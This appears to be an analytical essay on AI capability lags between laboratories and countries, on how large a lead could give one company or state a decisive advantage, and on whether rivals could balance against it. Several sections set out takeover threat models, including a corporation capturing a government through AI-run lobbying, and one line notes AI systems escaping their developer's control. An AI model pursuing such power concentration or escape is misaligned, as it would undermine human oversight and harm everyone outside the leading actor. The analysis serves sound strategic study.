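Training and running the largest models takes enormous numbers of specialised chips. Segal reports that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's computing performance in clusters of AI chips and China had 15 percent. American companies and investors put more than $109 billion into AI in 2024, while the US government budgeted about $3.3 billion for non-defence AI research in 2025. Countries such as India and Japan hope to specialise in some part of the industry. Segal thinks they may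 never catch up if models keep getting more expensive and start to speed up AI research.

However, a follower can reach an existing level with far less computing power than the leader used. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴, about an eleventh as many. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within 2 points of it. Epoch calls its GPT-5 figure speculative, but even if it is several times too high, Moonshot needed much less. A shortage of chips is therefore a bigger obstacle to a country taking the lead than to it following closely.

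The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and Chinese laboratories have got around this by renting computers in other Asian countries. Tom's Hardware reports that the US Commerce Department has tightened its rules on such rentals, leaving data centres in the region with spare capacity. Z.ai has reportedly postponed releases as a result, and DeepSeek is moving to chips from the Chinese company Huawei. We can't yet tell how much the tighter rules will slow Chinese development. Chinese laboratories cut their lag from 14 months in May 2024 despite earlier restrictions, but we don't know how close they would have come without those restrictions.

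AI labs have also become more secretive. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it did not disclose the model's size or how much computing power it had used. Some companies now hide their models' step-by-step reasoning, and in October 2026 Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation.

### Models the public can't test

A laboratory can use its best model for months before customers see it. Outsiders usually date the lag from public releases, which gives:

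real lag = public lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

Suppose the leader finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and a follower finishes an equally capable one in September and releases it in October. The releases are six months apart, but the follower was eight months behind.

Anthropic announced in April 2026 that a model called Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities by itself. Partners in its Project Glasswing programme were already using the model to find and fix flaws. Anthropic released its first public model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, in June, so measuring the lag from that release would start the count about two months late. AISI tested Mythos Preview and counted it, with GPT-5.5, among the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen. It warned that its 4-to-7-month figure was not a prediction of how soon open models would repeat those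 jumps.

OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber risk, the highest in its safety framework (*Path to Astra*, 2026). The public version refuses only advanced cyber requests, and a small group of testers has the full capabilities. Outsiders who test the public version will therefore underestimate what OpenAI can do. Rivals also can't easily distil skills that the model refuses to use for them, so restricted access may make their lag longer as well as harder to see.

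In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI also published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had written. Many include proofs that a computer can check, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. The manuscripts are good evidence that OpenAI had a model better at mathematics than its public products, but we can't tell from them how many months ahead it was, or whether it was better at anything else.

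The second-placed laboratory may have an unreleased model too, so public scores could understate or overstate the gap between the top two. They are more likely to understate the lead over open-weight developers, because the most serious restrictions so far have been on closed American models.

### From a new model to ordinary work

Frontier performance soon becomes affordable to run. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the best models. However, companies have been much slower to use capable models well than to gain access to them.

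The share of US firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to Census Bureau figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok discussed in August 2026. At that rate, it would take more than four and a half years to reach 50 percent, though adoption often speeds up before it levels off. Large companies are further along. The consulting firm McKinsey found in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40 percent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, up from 27 percent a year before. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent.

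Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI's wider economic effects to take decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing better methods, turning them into products and getting people and organisations to change how they work. That last step depends on training, law and habit, which better models do little to speed up. They especially doubt that AI will spread quickly in work where mistakes are dangerous. They cite a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

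Survey evidence seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) found that about 40 percent of working-age Americans had used generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's launch, a faster uptake than that of the personal computer or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that these surveys count people who use a chatbot only occasionally, and that trying one is free, whereas a computer was a major purchase. Scott Alexander, writing for the AI Futures Project in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), argued that professionals were already using chatbots in serious work without waiting for their institutions to change.

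Both sides may be right about different kinds of work. In June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, 21 large organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before that model, according to Epoch AI. The timing strongly suggests, but doesn't prove, that AI found them. Attackers can move quickly too. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the fixes, at about $1,000 per attack.

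One team can do cybersecurity work alone, and it soon learns whether an attack or a fix has worked. A hospital can't reorganise itself so easily. Armed forces probably fall in between. A military cyber unit could start using a new model within weeks, but the history of aircraft carriers suggests that rebuilding a whole force around a new technology takes many years.

### Which gap matters for state power?

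| Gap | Newest measurements | Basis | Bearing on state power |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to second laboratory | About two to three months (May 2026); under two months (June 2026) | ECI scores; Artificial Analysis index | Indirect, unless the laboratories are in rival countries |
| Closed to open-weight | Four to six months overall (May 2026); 6–7 months in cyber (October 2026) | ECI and Epoch's cyber index | Strongest for states with no leading laboratory |
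| United States to China | About 8 months (April 2026); perhaps nine later | CAISI's tests; a press projection | The most direct of the four |
| Frontier to ordinary use | 22% of US firms use AI; 37% of companies report any effect on profit (2026) | Census and McKinsey surveys | Slow for the economy, possibly fast for cyber operations |

The gap between the United States and China affects the balance of power between states most directly. When Anthropic overtakes OpenAI, the US government gains or loses little, because both companies are American and it can buy from either. It would matter much more if a Chinese laboratory overtook both. But a government benefits from a national lead only if it can use its companies' models. Segal argues that the Chinese Communist Party clearly controls China's technology firms, while the US government and American AI companies still dispute who should govern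 the technology.

The lags also don't measure how much of a capability each state can use. If two countries had the same model and one had five times the computing power, roughly the American advantage over China in Segal's figures, that country could run five times as many copies of the model. Its rival could have no capability lag and still have fewer automated programmers, analysts or hackers.

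## How large an AI lead would give one actor dominance?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compared the gap between the leading AI project and the next one with the length of the "takeoff", the time AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. He did not say how many months or years of lead would be decisive.

A project with a six-month lead would finish a week-long takeoff before any other project started, but in a thirty-year takeoff, a competitor six months behind would have nearly everything the leader has throughout. Takeoffs of intermediate length are harder to judge. If takeoff lasts a year, the second project is halfway through when the first finishes, but if progress speeds up, the second project still has most of the progress to make. As Katja Grace summarises the chapter, a project that starts just behind may still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence,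 meaning AI much better than the best people at nearly everything.

In Bostrom's historical examples, the leader was a few months to a few years ahead, and today's AI lags are at the short end of that range. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, gave a median estimate of about one year to get from AI that outperforms the best programmers to superintelligence, even with no extra computing power for training. Their margins of error are wide, but in a one-year takeoff, a lead of six or eight months could matter a great deal.

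A leader must also want to use its advantage. Bostrom thought an AI would be more likely to do so than a human group. One reader in Grace's group suggested that the United States would have refused a 50/50 gamble between world rule and destruction, whereas an AI without human caution might accept it.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave a more sceptical view in a guest section of Grace's post. He argued that new technologies seldom let a small group dominate, because the rest of the world does more research than the group can. He also argued that the group usually sells its technology, since it is more useful when more people use it. He estimated that a team with a $1 billion budget would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else. That would bring its output to $10 trillion a year, about an eighth of the world's at the time. He added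 in the comments that a 1,000-fold increase would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries.

A project with a larger budget would need a smaller jump. One that spent $100 billion a year, roughly what American companies and investors together put into AI in 2024, would need only a 100-fold increase to reach the same $10 trillion.

Another reader objected that a project could succeed without outproducing the world, for instance by overpowering its armies or stealing what others make. Christiano replied that governments were more likely to seize a very rich firm's assets than to let the firm steal theirs. But he allowed that if AI research suddenly became far more valuable than everything else, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources could end up with 90 percent, a possibility his arithmetic leaves out. He thought this unlikely, partly because it would have to surprise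 nearly everyone.

### Kokotajlo's thirty years

In a 2019 post, Kokotajlo argues that one project could dominate without a sudden jump and without doing more research than the rest of the world combined. He starts from Christiano's forecast that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster.

Kokotajlo first asks how large a lead would have been decisive in the industrial era. He imagines rating countries' ability to make war using the Elo system from chess, in which a 400-point advantage means winning about 90 percent of the time. He claims that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country would have rated at least 400 points above the entire world of thirty years earlier. His examples include the Germany of 1939 facing the world of 1910, and the iron-hulled steamships that made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If a thirty-year lead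 was enough then, and progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough in future.

A project could get that far ahead by keeping its own innovations secret while using all the public ones. Suppose the world publishes 100 innovations a year, while project A makes and hoards 10 and project B makes and hoards 8. After five years, A can use 550 innovations and B can use 540. A has the most even though the rest of the world innovates more than ten times as fast, and its lead over B keeps growing. If having more innovations also helps a project make new ones, the gap widens faster.

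Hoarding innovations works only if they stay secret. Kokotajlo argues that leaks and spying won't speed up 10 to 100 times along with technological progress, because they depend on people in ordinary human institutions. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic bomb project and still got the bomb four years after the United States. He also doubts that a leading project would have to sell its secrets to survive. When he wrote, Google's DeepMind was losing something like a billion dollars a year, and its parent company covered the losses.

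Kokotajlo concluded that, given such a takeoff, there was at least a 30 percent chance that a single project could take over the world. In his illustrative story, the leader's one-year lead narrows to six months, which he equates with 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress. But he started from a forecast of progress at 10 to 100 times the industrial pace, which would make six months equal to only 5 to 50 years. His higher figures require progress at 30 to 300 times the industrial pace.

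The claim about thirty years is hard to check, because no great power has ever been that far ahead of all the others in everything. The American atomic monopoly was a huge lead in one weapon, and it did not give the United States dominance. Kokotajlo means a lead in everything, which would certainly be more powerful. Still, most of his examples concern winning battles, and a conqueror also has to keep control of what it captures.

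Kokotajlo considers the objection that other countries could unite against a hoarder and deny it their own "public" technology. He replies that coalitions to share AI research would be harder to run than trade embargoes, because AI progress depends on a few exceptional people talking face to face. He adds that a successful coalition would itself be another project that could gain a decisive advantage. The first reply looks weaker now that computing power matters so much to AI progress, since governments can pool or withhold chips more easily than conversations. Under the second, a coalition of many countries could come to dominate the rest, which would still be a serious concentration of power but very different from a takeover by one company.

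### How leads shrink when progress speeds up

Kokotajlo later added a note to the post saying that he had "made a big mistake" in the original argument. In January 2021, he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage) that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time.

Suppose a project has 30 ideas that its nearest competitor lacks, and the competitor gains 10 ideas a year, so the lead is three years. If research becomes ten times faster, the competitor gains 100 ideas a year and can catch up on those 30 in under four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 300 ideas that the competitor lacks.

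Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The same would happen if every project hoarded all its ideas. But if 90 percent of the leader's new ideas came from public discoveries, it would be like a strong wind pushing both cars. The distance between them would grow only slightly, and the gap in seconds would shrink sharply.

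He now thinks keeping a three-year lead throughout such a takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century. He still believes a shorter lead becomes sufficient as progress speeds up. He also thinks doing 30 percent of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough to give a single corporation a decisive advantage.

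A simple formula shows how much depends on this correction. It comes from none of these writers and is only an illustration:

equivalent lead = L × s^(1−e)

L is the follower's lag today, s is how many times faster progress becomes, and e is how strongly the lag shrinks as progress accelerates. The result is the leader's advantage in years of progress at today's pace. If e is 0, the lag lasts just as long but much more progress happens during it, as with the two cars. If e is 1, the lag shrinks in proportion to the speed-up, so the leader's advantage stays the same.

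| Lag today | Speed-up | e = 0 | e = 0.5 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 30 times | 10 years | 1.8 years | 4 months |
| 7 months | 8 times | 4.7 years | 1.6 years | 7 months |
| 7 months | 30 times | 17.5 years | 3.2 years | 7 months |
| 7 months | 100 times | 58 years | 5.8 years | 7 months |

Four months is close to the recent average lag of open-weight models, and seven months is about the middle of the range for Chinese ones. Only one result in the table exceeds Kokotajlo's thirty years, and it assumes a 100-fold speed-up and a lag that doesn't shrink. For a seven-month lag to give a lead of more than thirty years at that speed-up, e would have to be below about 0.14. If e were 0.5, progress would have to become more than 2,600 times faster.

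The speed-up of eight comes from *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, by the research organisation Forethought. It estimates that once AI could do AI research itself, software progress would at first be 2 to 32 times faster than in 2020–2024, with a median of 8, and would then probably accelerate further. Weapons and factories would improve more slowly than software, because engineers have to build and test them. So even a lead equivalent to ten years of progress in AI software would not mean weapons ten years more advanced.

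### What determines how fast a lag shrinks

There is no good estimate of e. Over the past two centuries, new technologies have reached other countries sooner and sooner, which suggests that e has been above zero. But the telegraph, aeroplanes and wider trade made copying easier during that time, and nobody knows whether copying would get easier in a similar way during an AI takeoff. In AI itself, the Chinese lag is shorter than it was in mid-2024, but the average open-weight lag has grown slightly since 2025. These changes are weak evidence about a takeoff, because AI progress has not yet sped up by anything like a factor of ten.

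Kokotajlo's point about leaks is the best reason to expect a low e. A spy still needs years to gain a position of trust, and an engineer who changes employers has to explain what she knows to her new colleagues. If AI systems took over the research, fewer people would know the secrets. Kokotajlo agreed, in reply to a comment on his 2021 review, that this would help a leader, but he was unsure whether it would outweigh the automatic shrinking of leads.

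Followers would have AI too. A laboratory that obtained a description of a competitor's method could use its own systems to reconstruct the rest. If those systems were six months behind the leader's but already better than human researchers, they would copy the method much faster than people could, though perhaps more slowly than the leader could invent new methods.

A rival might also be slow to use what it stole. Bostrom thought that even a rival who monitored the leader closely could need months to change its approach. One of Grace's readers asked why the rival couldn't just run the leader's code. Another answered that the rival might take a while to accept that its own approach was losing, and that the code might be written for different computers from the rival's. These obstacles would have delayed a rival more in 2014 than they would now, because the most valuable thing to steal is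 now a finished model.

Much therefore depends on the leader's choices. The value of e should be nearer 1 if the leader publishes research and sells its best models than if it does neither. But a leader that sells nothing has less money for computers and may fall behind a competitor that sells its models.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A leader might also gain dominance through economic growth. Tom Davidson examines this route in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), setting aside whether other countries would respond with force. With ordinary exponential growth, two countries that grow at the same percentage rate keep the same relative size forever. Davidson considers what happens if growth is superexponential instead, so that the percentage rate itself rises as an economy gets bigger. He uses this equation:

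Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time in years, and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment equals k times current output, so a country with twice the output grows at twice the rate.

Suppose country A starts with 60 units of output and country B with 40, and they don't trade or learn from each other. If k is 0.0005, A grows at 3 percent a year at the start and B at 2 percent.

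| Year | Output of A | Output of B | A's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 20 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

B needs 16.7 years to reach A's starting output of 60, and it stays 16.7 years behind A from then on. As with Kokotajlo's two cars, the gap in output grows rapidly even though the gap in time stays the same. The equation gives A infinite output four months after year 33, so it can't describe a real economy for long. Davidson's argument only requires growth to become fast for a while before it meets some limit. He calculates that if a leader is 14 years ahead when output starts doubling every two years, it is seven doublings ahead and produces 128 times as much as the follower, or more than 99 percent of their combined output.

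### Why growth might accelerate, and why many economists doubt it

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) explains why standard economic models can produce explosive growth. In the past, an economy could invest in machines and research but could not quickly make more workers. If AI could do people's jobs, the economy could spend its output on more AI workers, which would produce more output.

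In one of their models, output is Y = A·K^β. K is capital, which now includes the computers that do the work, and A is the level of technology. β describes how much output rises when only capital grows. If β is 1, doubling the capital doubles output. Growth accelerates if:

β + λ/φ > 1

The ratio λ/φ describes how strongly technology responds to research investment, and is lower when new ideas are harder to find. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate of about 0.32 for the United States, so β only has to be above 0.68. Growth could therefore accelerate even if each extra computer added somewhat less than the one before.

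They also try a model in which technology never improves. If the computers needed to replace one worker cost $15,000 and the economy invested about a fifth of its output, output would grow by more than 30 percent a year. The $15,000 figure comes from a rough estimate of how much computation the human brain does, and it depends on AI software being as efficient as the brain.

Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as more than 30 percent a year, about ten times the usual rate in rich countries. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They warn against confidence in that estimate because it relies on applying economic models far outside the conditions in which they have been tested.

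Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect such a large acceleration. One of their main reasons is that parts of the economy that improve slowly can hold back the rest. Suppose AI does 90 percent of the work in an economy instantly and for free, but the other 10 percent takes people as long as before. Output can then rise at most tenfold, however good the AI becomes. Land, energy, regulation and a preference for human teachers or nurses could all have this effect. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that most of these objections lack estimates of how low the limit would be. They take regulation more seriously, but think it could hold growth down everywhere only with lasting cooperation between governments.

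Even a limited boom, such as a tenfold rise in output over twenty years (about 12 percent growth a year), could upset the balance between countries. If country A in the example got its whole tenfold gain before B got any, A's share of their combined output would rise from 60 to 94 percent. B could later make the same gain and return to 40 percent, so A's dominance would be temporary unless it used its lead to prevent B from catching up.

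### The 50 percent threshold

In the example, A and B don't trade. Davidson argues that when countries do trade, the size of the whole trading bloc determines how fast its members grow. The United States produces about 25 percent of world output. If it stopped trading with other countries, those producing the other 75 percent could trade with each other and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else.

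Davidson thinks that the United States could pass this threshold because of its lead in AI. He notes that Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and says that a similar rise would take the American share to about 70 percent. In a footnote, he multiplies the ratio of American output to everyone else's by eight, so that 1:3 becomes 8:3, or roughly 72 percent. This is reasonable, since multiplying the 25 percent share itself would give an impossible 200 percent, and for a share as small as Britain's the two methods give nearly the same answer.

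A bigger problem is that Davidson's figures for Britain, 1 percent and 8 percent, are for 1500 and 1900, and 1500 is more than two centuries before the Industrial Revolution. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated Britain's share at about 3 percent in 1700, 5 percent in 1820 and 9 percent in 1870. Applying the change from 1700 to 1870 to the United States raises its share to only about 52 percent, and applying the change from 1820 to 1870 raises it to about 38 percent. Population growth also accounted for some of Britain's rise. The British precedent therefore puts the United States near the threshold, and whether it crosses depends on the starting date. Britain is also the only such precedent, and Davidson doesn't claim that AI would repeat it.

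A group of allies could pass 50 percent of world GDP more easily than a single country could. Davidson adds up the shares of the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia and gets just over 50 percent at market exchange rates. Adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries gives a better guide to how much each country physically produces, and it puts the same group well below half.

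Even a bloc with more than half of world output would have trouble doing without the rest of the world. Making advanced chips, for example, depends on firms in several countries, including the Dutch company ASML, whose machines are essential. Davidson supposes that a complete break might cut everyone's output to a third. The leader would keep its share of world output and could still outgrow the others, and if output was doubling every year, it would soon make up the loss. He thinks the leader would more likely separate gradually or use the threat of a break to get better terms.

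Members of a winning bloc might also fear that part of the bloc would later outgrow the rest. If 51 people out of 100 can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology could hold a bloc of countries together, and that a single country's government could stop part of its own economy from breaking away.

### Would other countries catch up?

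Davidson finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection to his argument, because others can copy what the leader has to discover. He says that when OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, even a graph showing that the model did better with more computation made it easier for others to build something similar. A government might limit this spread, but it would have to block sales that its own companies badly wanted to make.

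American AI companies would have strong reasons to sell abroad. Even with highly capable AI, they would still need factories, raw materials and manual workers, most of which are in other countries. American AI might direct workers in German factories to build new kinds of robots, for example, and those robots would then be in Germany. Davidson concludes that one country could probably outgrow the rest of the world only if it made a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks a group that had seized power in a coup, or an American-led bloc that wanted to leave authoritarian countries behind, might do this.

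Kokotajlo disagreed in the comments. He argued that if one country's technology advanced at 100 times the normal speed, engineers elsewhere would need months or years to take a new product apart and learn to make it, and by then it would be obsolete. He thought a country with a months-long lead might outgrow everyone else if nobody attacked or blockaded it. He gave Israel as an example, then conceded that the United States would catch up quickly because it had so much more computing power.

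Davidson asked why copying should speed up less than inventing if AI did both. He had assumed followers would have powerful AI of their own, or access to the leader's, while Kokotajlo had assumed they would rely mostly on human engineers. Once they had cleared this up, Davidson agreed that Germany might copy too slowly if its AI was six months behind during a very fast takeoff. They still disagreed about how long the leader would stay that far ahead and how fast it could build factories and robots. Davidson also thought firms such as ASML could demand a large share of the profits, since they could wait a few months and deal with the next AI company instead.

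The evidence on catch-up growth partly supports each of them. Japan, South Korea and later China grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting methods developed elsewhere. South Korea's income per person rose from less than a tenth of the American level in 1960 to about two thirds by the late 2010s. But this took almost sixty years, and many countries never managed it. Britain's income per person, for example, was about five times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today.

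Countries that caught up did so while the leader was growing at about 2 percent a year. If the leader's output doubled every year, a follower growing as fast as South Korea did during its catch-up would soon be far behind. These cases are evidence that copying works, but not that followers copy faster when the leader grows faster.

### Space

Even if others eventually caught up, a temporary lead could become a permanent advantage. Davidson argues that a country far ahead could claim resources that nobody yet owns, above all in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever could collect the rest would have vastly more energy than everyone still on Earth combined.

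If countries claimed these resources in proportion to their output, no one's share would change at first, but the division could last. Suppose the leader had 90 percent of world output for a few years and claimed 90 percent of the solar system. Its rivals might later have equally good technology but only a tenth of the resources. If the first to arrive could take everything, a country with 60 percent of output might end up with nearly all the resources. Davidson finds this plausible but doesn't try to settle whether it would happen. His argument also assumes that the leader could build a large industry in space before the others caught up, which makes it much more speculative than his argument about trade.

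### A single company

Davidson considers it unlikely, but surprisingly plausible, that a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. The company would first have to get a monopoly on the best AI, perhaps by automating its research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's AI chips. It would then control nearly all the world's intellectual work, but would still need machines, buildings and robots.

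Davidson puts the world's stock of such physical capital at about $400 trillion, far more than any company could buy, so a company would have to build capital that builds more capital. Suppose it starts with $1 trillion worth and has nine months before a competitor's AI catches up. If its capital doubles every month, it will end up with $512 trillion, more than everyone else combined. At one doubling a year, which is what Davidson expects soon after AI can do all human work, it would have only about $1.7 trillion after nine months and would need more than eight and a half years to reach $400 trillion.

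He later raised his estimate of the company's chances, without saying by how much. He now thought the company's AI might improve a great deal before its software progress slowed down, and that this more advanced AI might design factories that doubled much faster. A company could refuse sales that helped competitors more easily than a country could, because a government has to restrain many firms at once. But the company would also need its own government not to intervene while the company became powerful enough to threaten the state.

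Christiano agreed that a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, and that this could happen over shorter periods as progress sped up. He doubted that a company could do the same. Kokotajlo replied in his 2021 review that he had imagined a corporation gaining control of the US government from within, never fighting the United States. He expected it to do this through lobbying and political campaigns that its AI had made far more effective.

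## Could rivals balance against an AI leader in time?

Other governments might form alliances or use force to stop an AI leader. Whether they would act in time depends partly on the same conditions that decided whether Qin's neighbours survived. Those states had to see the threat, copy Qin's methods, pay for a common defence and refuse its bribes, while each conquest made Qin stronger. Governments' actions since 2025 give early evidence of how they behave when competing over AI.

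### Seeing the threat

Qin's rivals knew which cities it had taken, but an AI leader may gain most of its advantage inside a few data centres. Other governments can watch the buildings by satellite, trace chip sales and test the leader's released models. They can't easily tell how good its unreleased models are, or how much AI research those models are already doing.

Political leaders think the stakes are high. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) that Donald Trump said "Whoever wins SI wins" after meeting Xi Jinping in November 2026. SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI. But countries that agree on the stakes may still disagree about whom to fear. Japan and India both have territorial disputes with China. Canada is more worried about relying on American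 technology companies, the subject of the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* (2026).

Levy and Thompson found that states fear armies more than navies, which suggests that whether rivals balance against an AI leader depends largely on how it uses its strength. A country that sells its AI abroad looks more like a trading sea power than an invader. The United States damaged that image in June 2026, when it shut down Anthropic's Fable 5, then the leading model. Leicht's *The Moonshot* (2026) explains that officials were worried about cybersecurity at home and chose export controls because they needed a strong tool quickly. Allied countries lost access as a side effect. Leicht concludes that no ally can truly rely on American frontier AI.

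### Copying the leader

China is trying to build its own AI industry, from chips to models. The United States has restricted its access to advanced chips since 2022. In November 2026 the best AI chip Chinese companies could buy under licence was the H200, which was no longer among Nvidia's newest. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had seen "a paucity of orders" for the H200, because China was developing its own chips. He thought those chips were "probably many years behind".

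A company interested only in profit would seldom turn down a better chip, so the missing orders suggest that China is accepting worse chips now to depend less on the United States later, which is a form of internal balancing. The evidence isn't perfect, because Bessent has reasons to present American policy as a success, and China set up a large state fund for its chip industry in 2014, long before the current race.

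American officials have also tried to stop Chinese companies from renting the chips they can't buy. In mid-November, the Commerce Department's export control bureau announced a rule requiring a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power (BIS, 2026). The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H200s, while the largest training clusters have more than 100,000 chips. The rule can also apply to chips already installed in a data centre if it starts renting them to Chinese customers.

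A US rule targeting remote access to GPUs took effect on 19 November and added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Earlier controls had not been fully effective. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* mentions that some of Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips had recently turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom.

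These controls may work better for a while than Britain's ban on exporting textile machinery, because knowledge alone isn't enough to get around them. A country that wants to train leading models needs huge numbers of new chips every few years, and only a few companies can make them. But the controls also give China a stronger reason to develop replacements. Global Times reports that Trump acknowledged this.

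Other countries are further behind. In 2025 the European Union announced a €20 billion fund for large AI data centres, and the Emirati company G42 and its American partners announced a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. Both projects rely on American chips, so the United States could still cut off the next generation of hardware. According to Global Times, Trump also said in November that he would not let American companies build data centres overseas. If he followed through, the Gulf plans would be in doubt.

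### Who would pay?

The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* calculates that the United States and China host around 90 percent of the world's supercomputing capacity. It proposes that the European Union, Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea share the cost of developing frontier AI, because it would probably be too expensive for any one of them. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) accepts that no middle power can match American or Chinese capabilities, but argues that middle powers can together keep some control over the technology they use.

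Canada and Germany have made a start on balancing. They signed a declaration on AI in February 2026 and launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance, according to CityNews' *Canada and Germany sign declaration of intent to grow AI field together* (2026). Mondaq's *Key Takeaways From All In 2026* (2026) reports that the Canadian AI company Cohere agreed to merge with Germany's Aleph Alpha, and that the two governments promised up to C$300 million for LawZero, a non-profit laboratory trying to develop a safer kind of AI. That sum is about 0.2 percent of what American companies and investors put into AI in 2024. Leicht would call efforts on this scale "sovereignty theatre" unless they lead to a model that can compete at the frontier.

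Qin's neighbours could hope to benefit from a common defence without contributing to it. An AI club could deny non-members the use of its model, so a country that wanted access would have to contribute. Suppose a competitive model costs $70 billion a year and seven members would each gain $15 billion from access to it. None would build it alone, but all would gain if they split the bill equally. Deterrence would be harder to fund than access, because if the club's existence restrained an AI superpower, outsiders would benefit from that restraint for free.

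### Dividing the opponents

On 15 November 2026, the United States signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains with Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (VOA, *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, 2026). The signatories promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. China's foreign ministry responded that it opposed closed, exclusive groupings.

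Five of the six countries that the European Council on Foreign Relations wanted in its club alongside the EU are on that list. News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reports that the European Commission, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands were expected to follow. So the states best placed to form a third bloc were joining an American one five months after they had lost access to Fable 5. They may still form their own bloc as well, since the declaration doesn't stop them from developing their own models. But the United States can offer each of them chips, models and often military protection, whereas a middle-power club can so far offer mainly plans. The relationship with Washington is unequal, though. Singapore signed on the Sunday, and by the Monday Washington had announced that the country would need licences for advanced chips.

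The leader also needs some of its partners, because the most advanced chips cannot be made without Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories. If these suppliers deserted it, as Napoleon's allies deserted him, they could do more damage than a coalition of countries with small laboratories, but they would have to be willing to lose their best customer.

### Does success add to the leader's power?

Qin had to govern the people it conquered, but a company doesn't need garrisons to keep the customers it gains for its AI model. It can spend the revenue on more chips and run extra copies of the model to do research. Those copies don't rebel as a conquered population might, so the company's gains should be much easier to hold than an empire's were, unless the AI systems escape its control.

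An AI leader still needs electricity for new data centres and has to protect its models from thieves. Its success in the market may also alarm governments, including its own. These burdens probably won't grow as steeply as the burden of holding distant provinces did, so in this respect AI seems more favourable to a leader than conquest was.

### Balancing or ordinary rivalry?

Kaufman and colleagues count an action as balancing only if it is aimed at checking a potential hegemon, and much of what governments are doing over AI doesn't have that aim.

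| Policy | Best description | Why |
|---|---|---|
| China's own chips and models | Internal balancing | China appears to be giving up better chips in order to need the United States less |
| US chip controls | A leader protecting its lead | They would count as balancing if we took China to be the likelier hegemon |
| The supply chain declaration | Mostly siding with the leader | Some members are also balancing against China |
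| Canadian–German cooperation | Hedging, with a little balancing | It reduces dependence but does not yet restrain anyone |
| Data centres in the Gulf | Siding with the leader | They rely on American chips and companies |
| US–China talks on AI | Risk management | Neither government gives up any capability |

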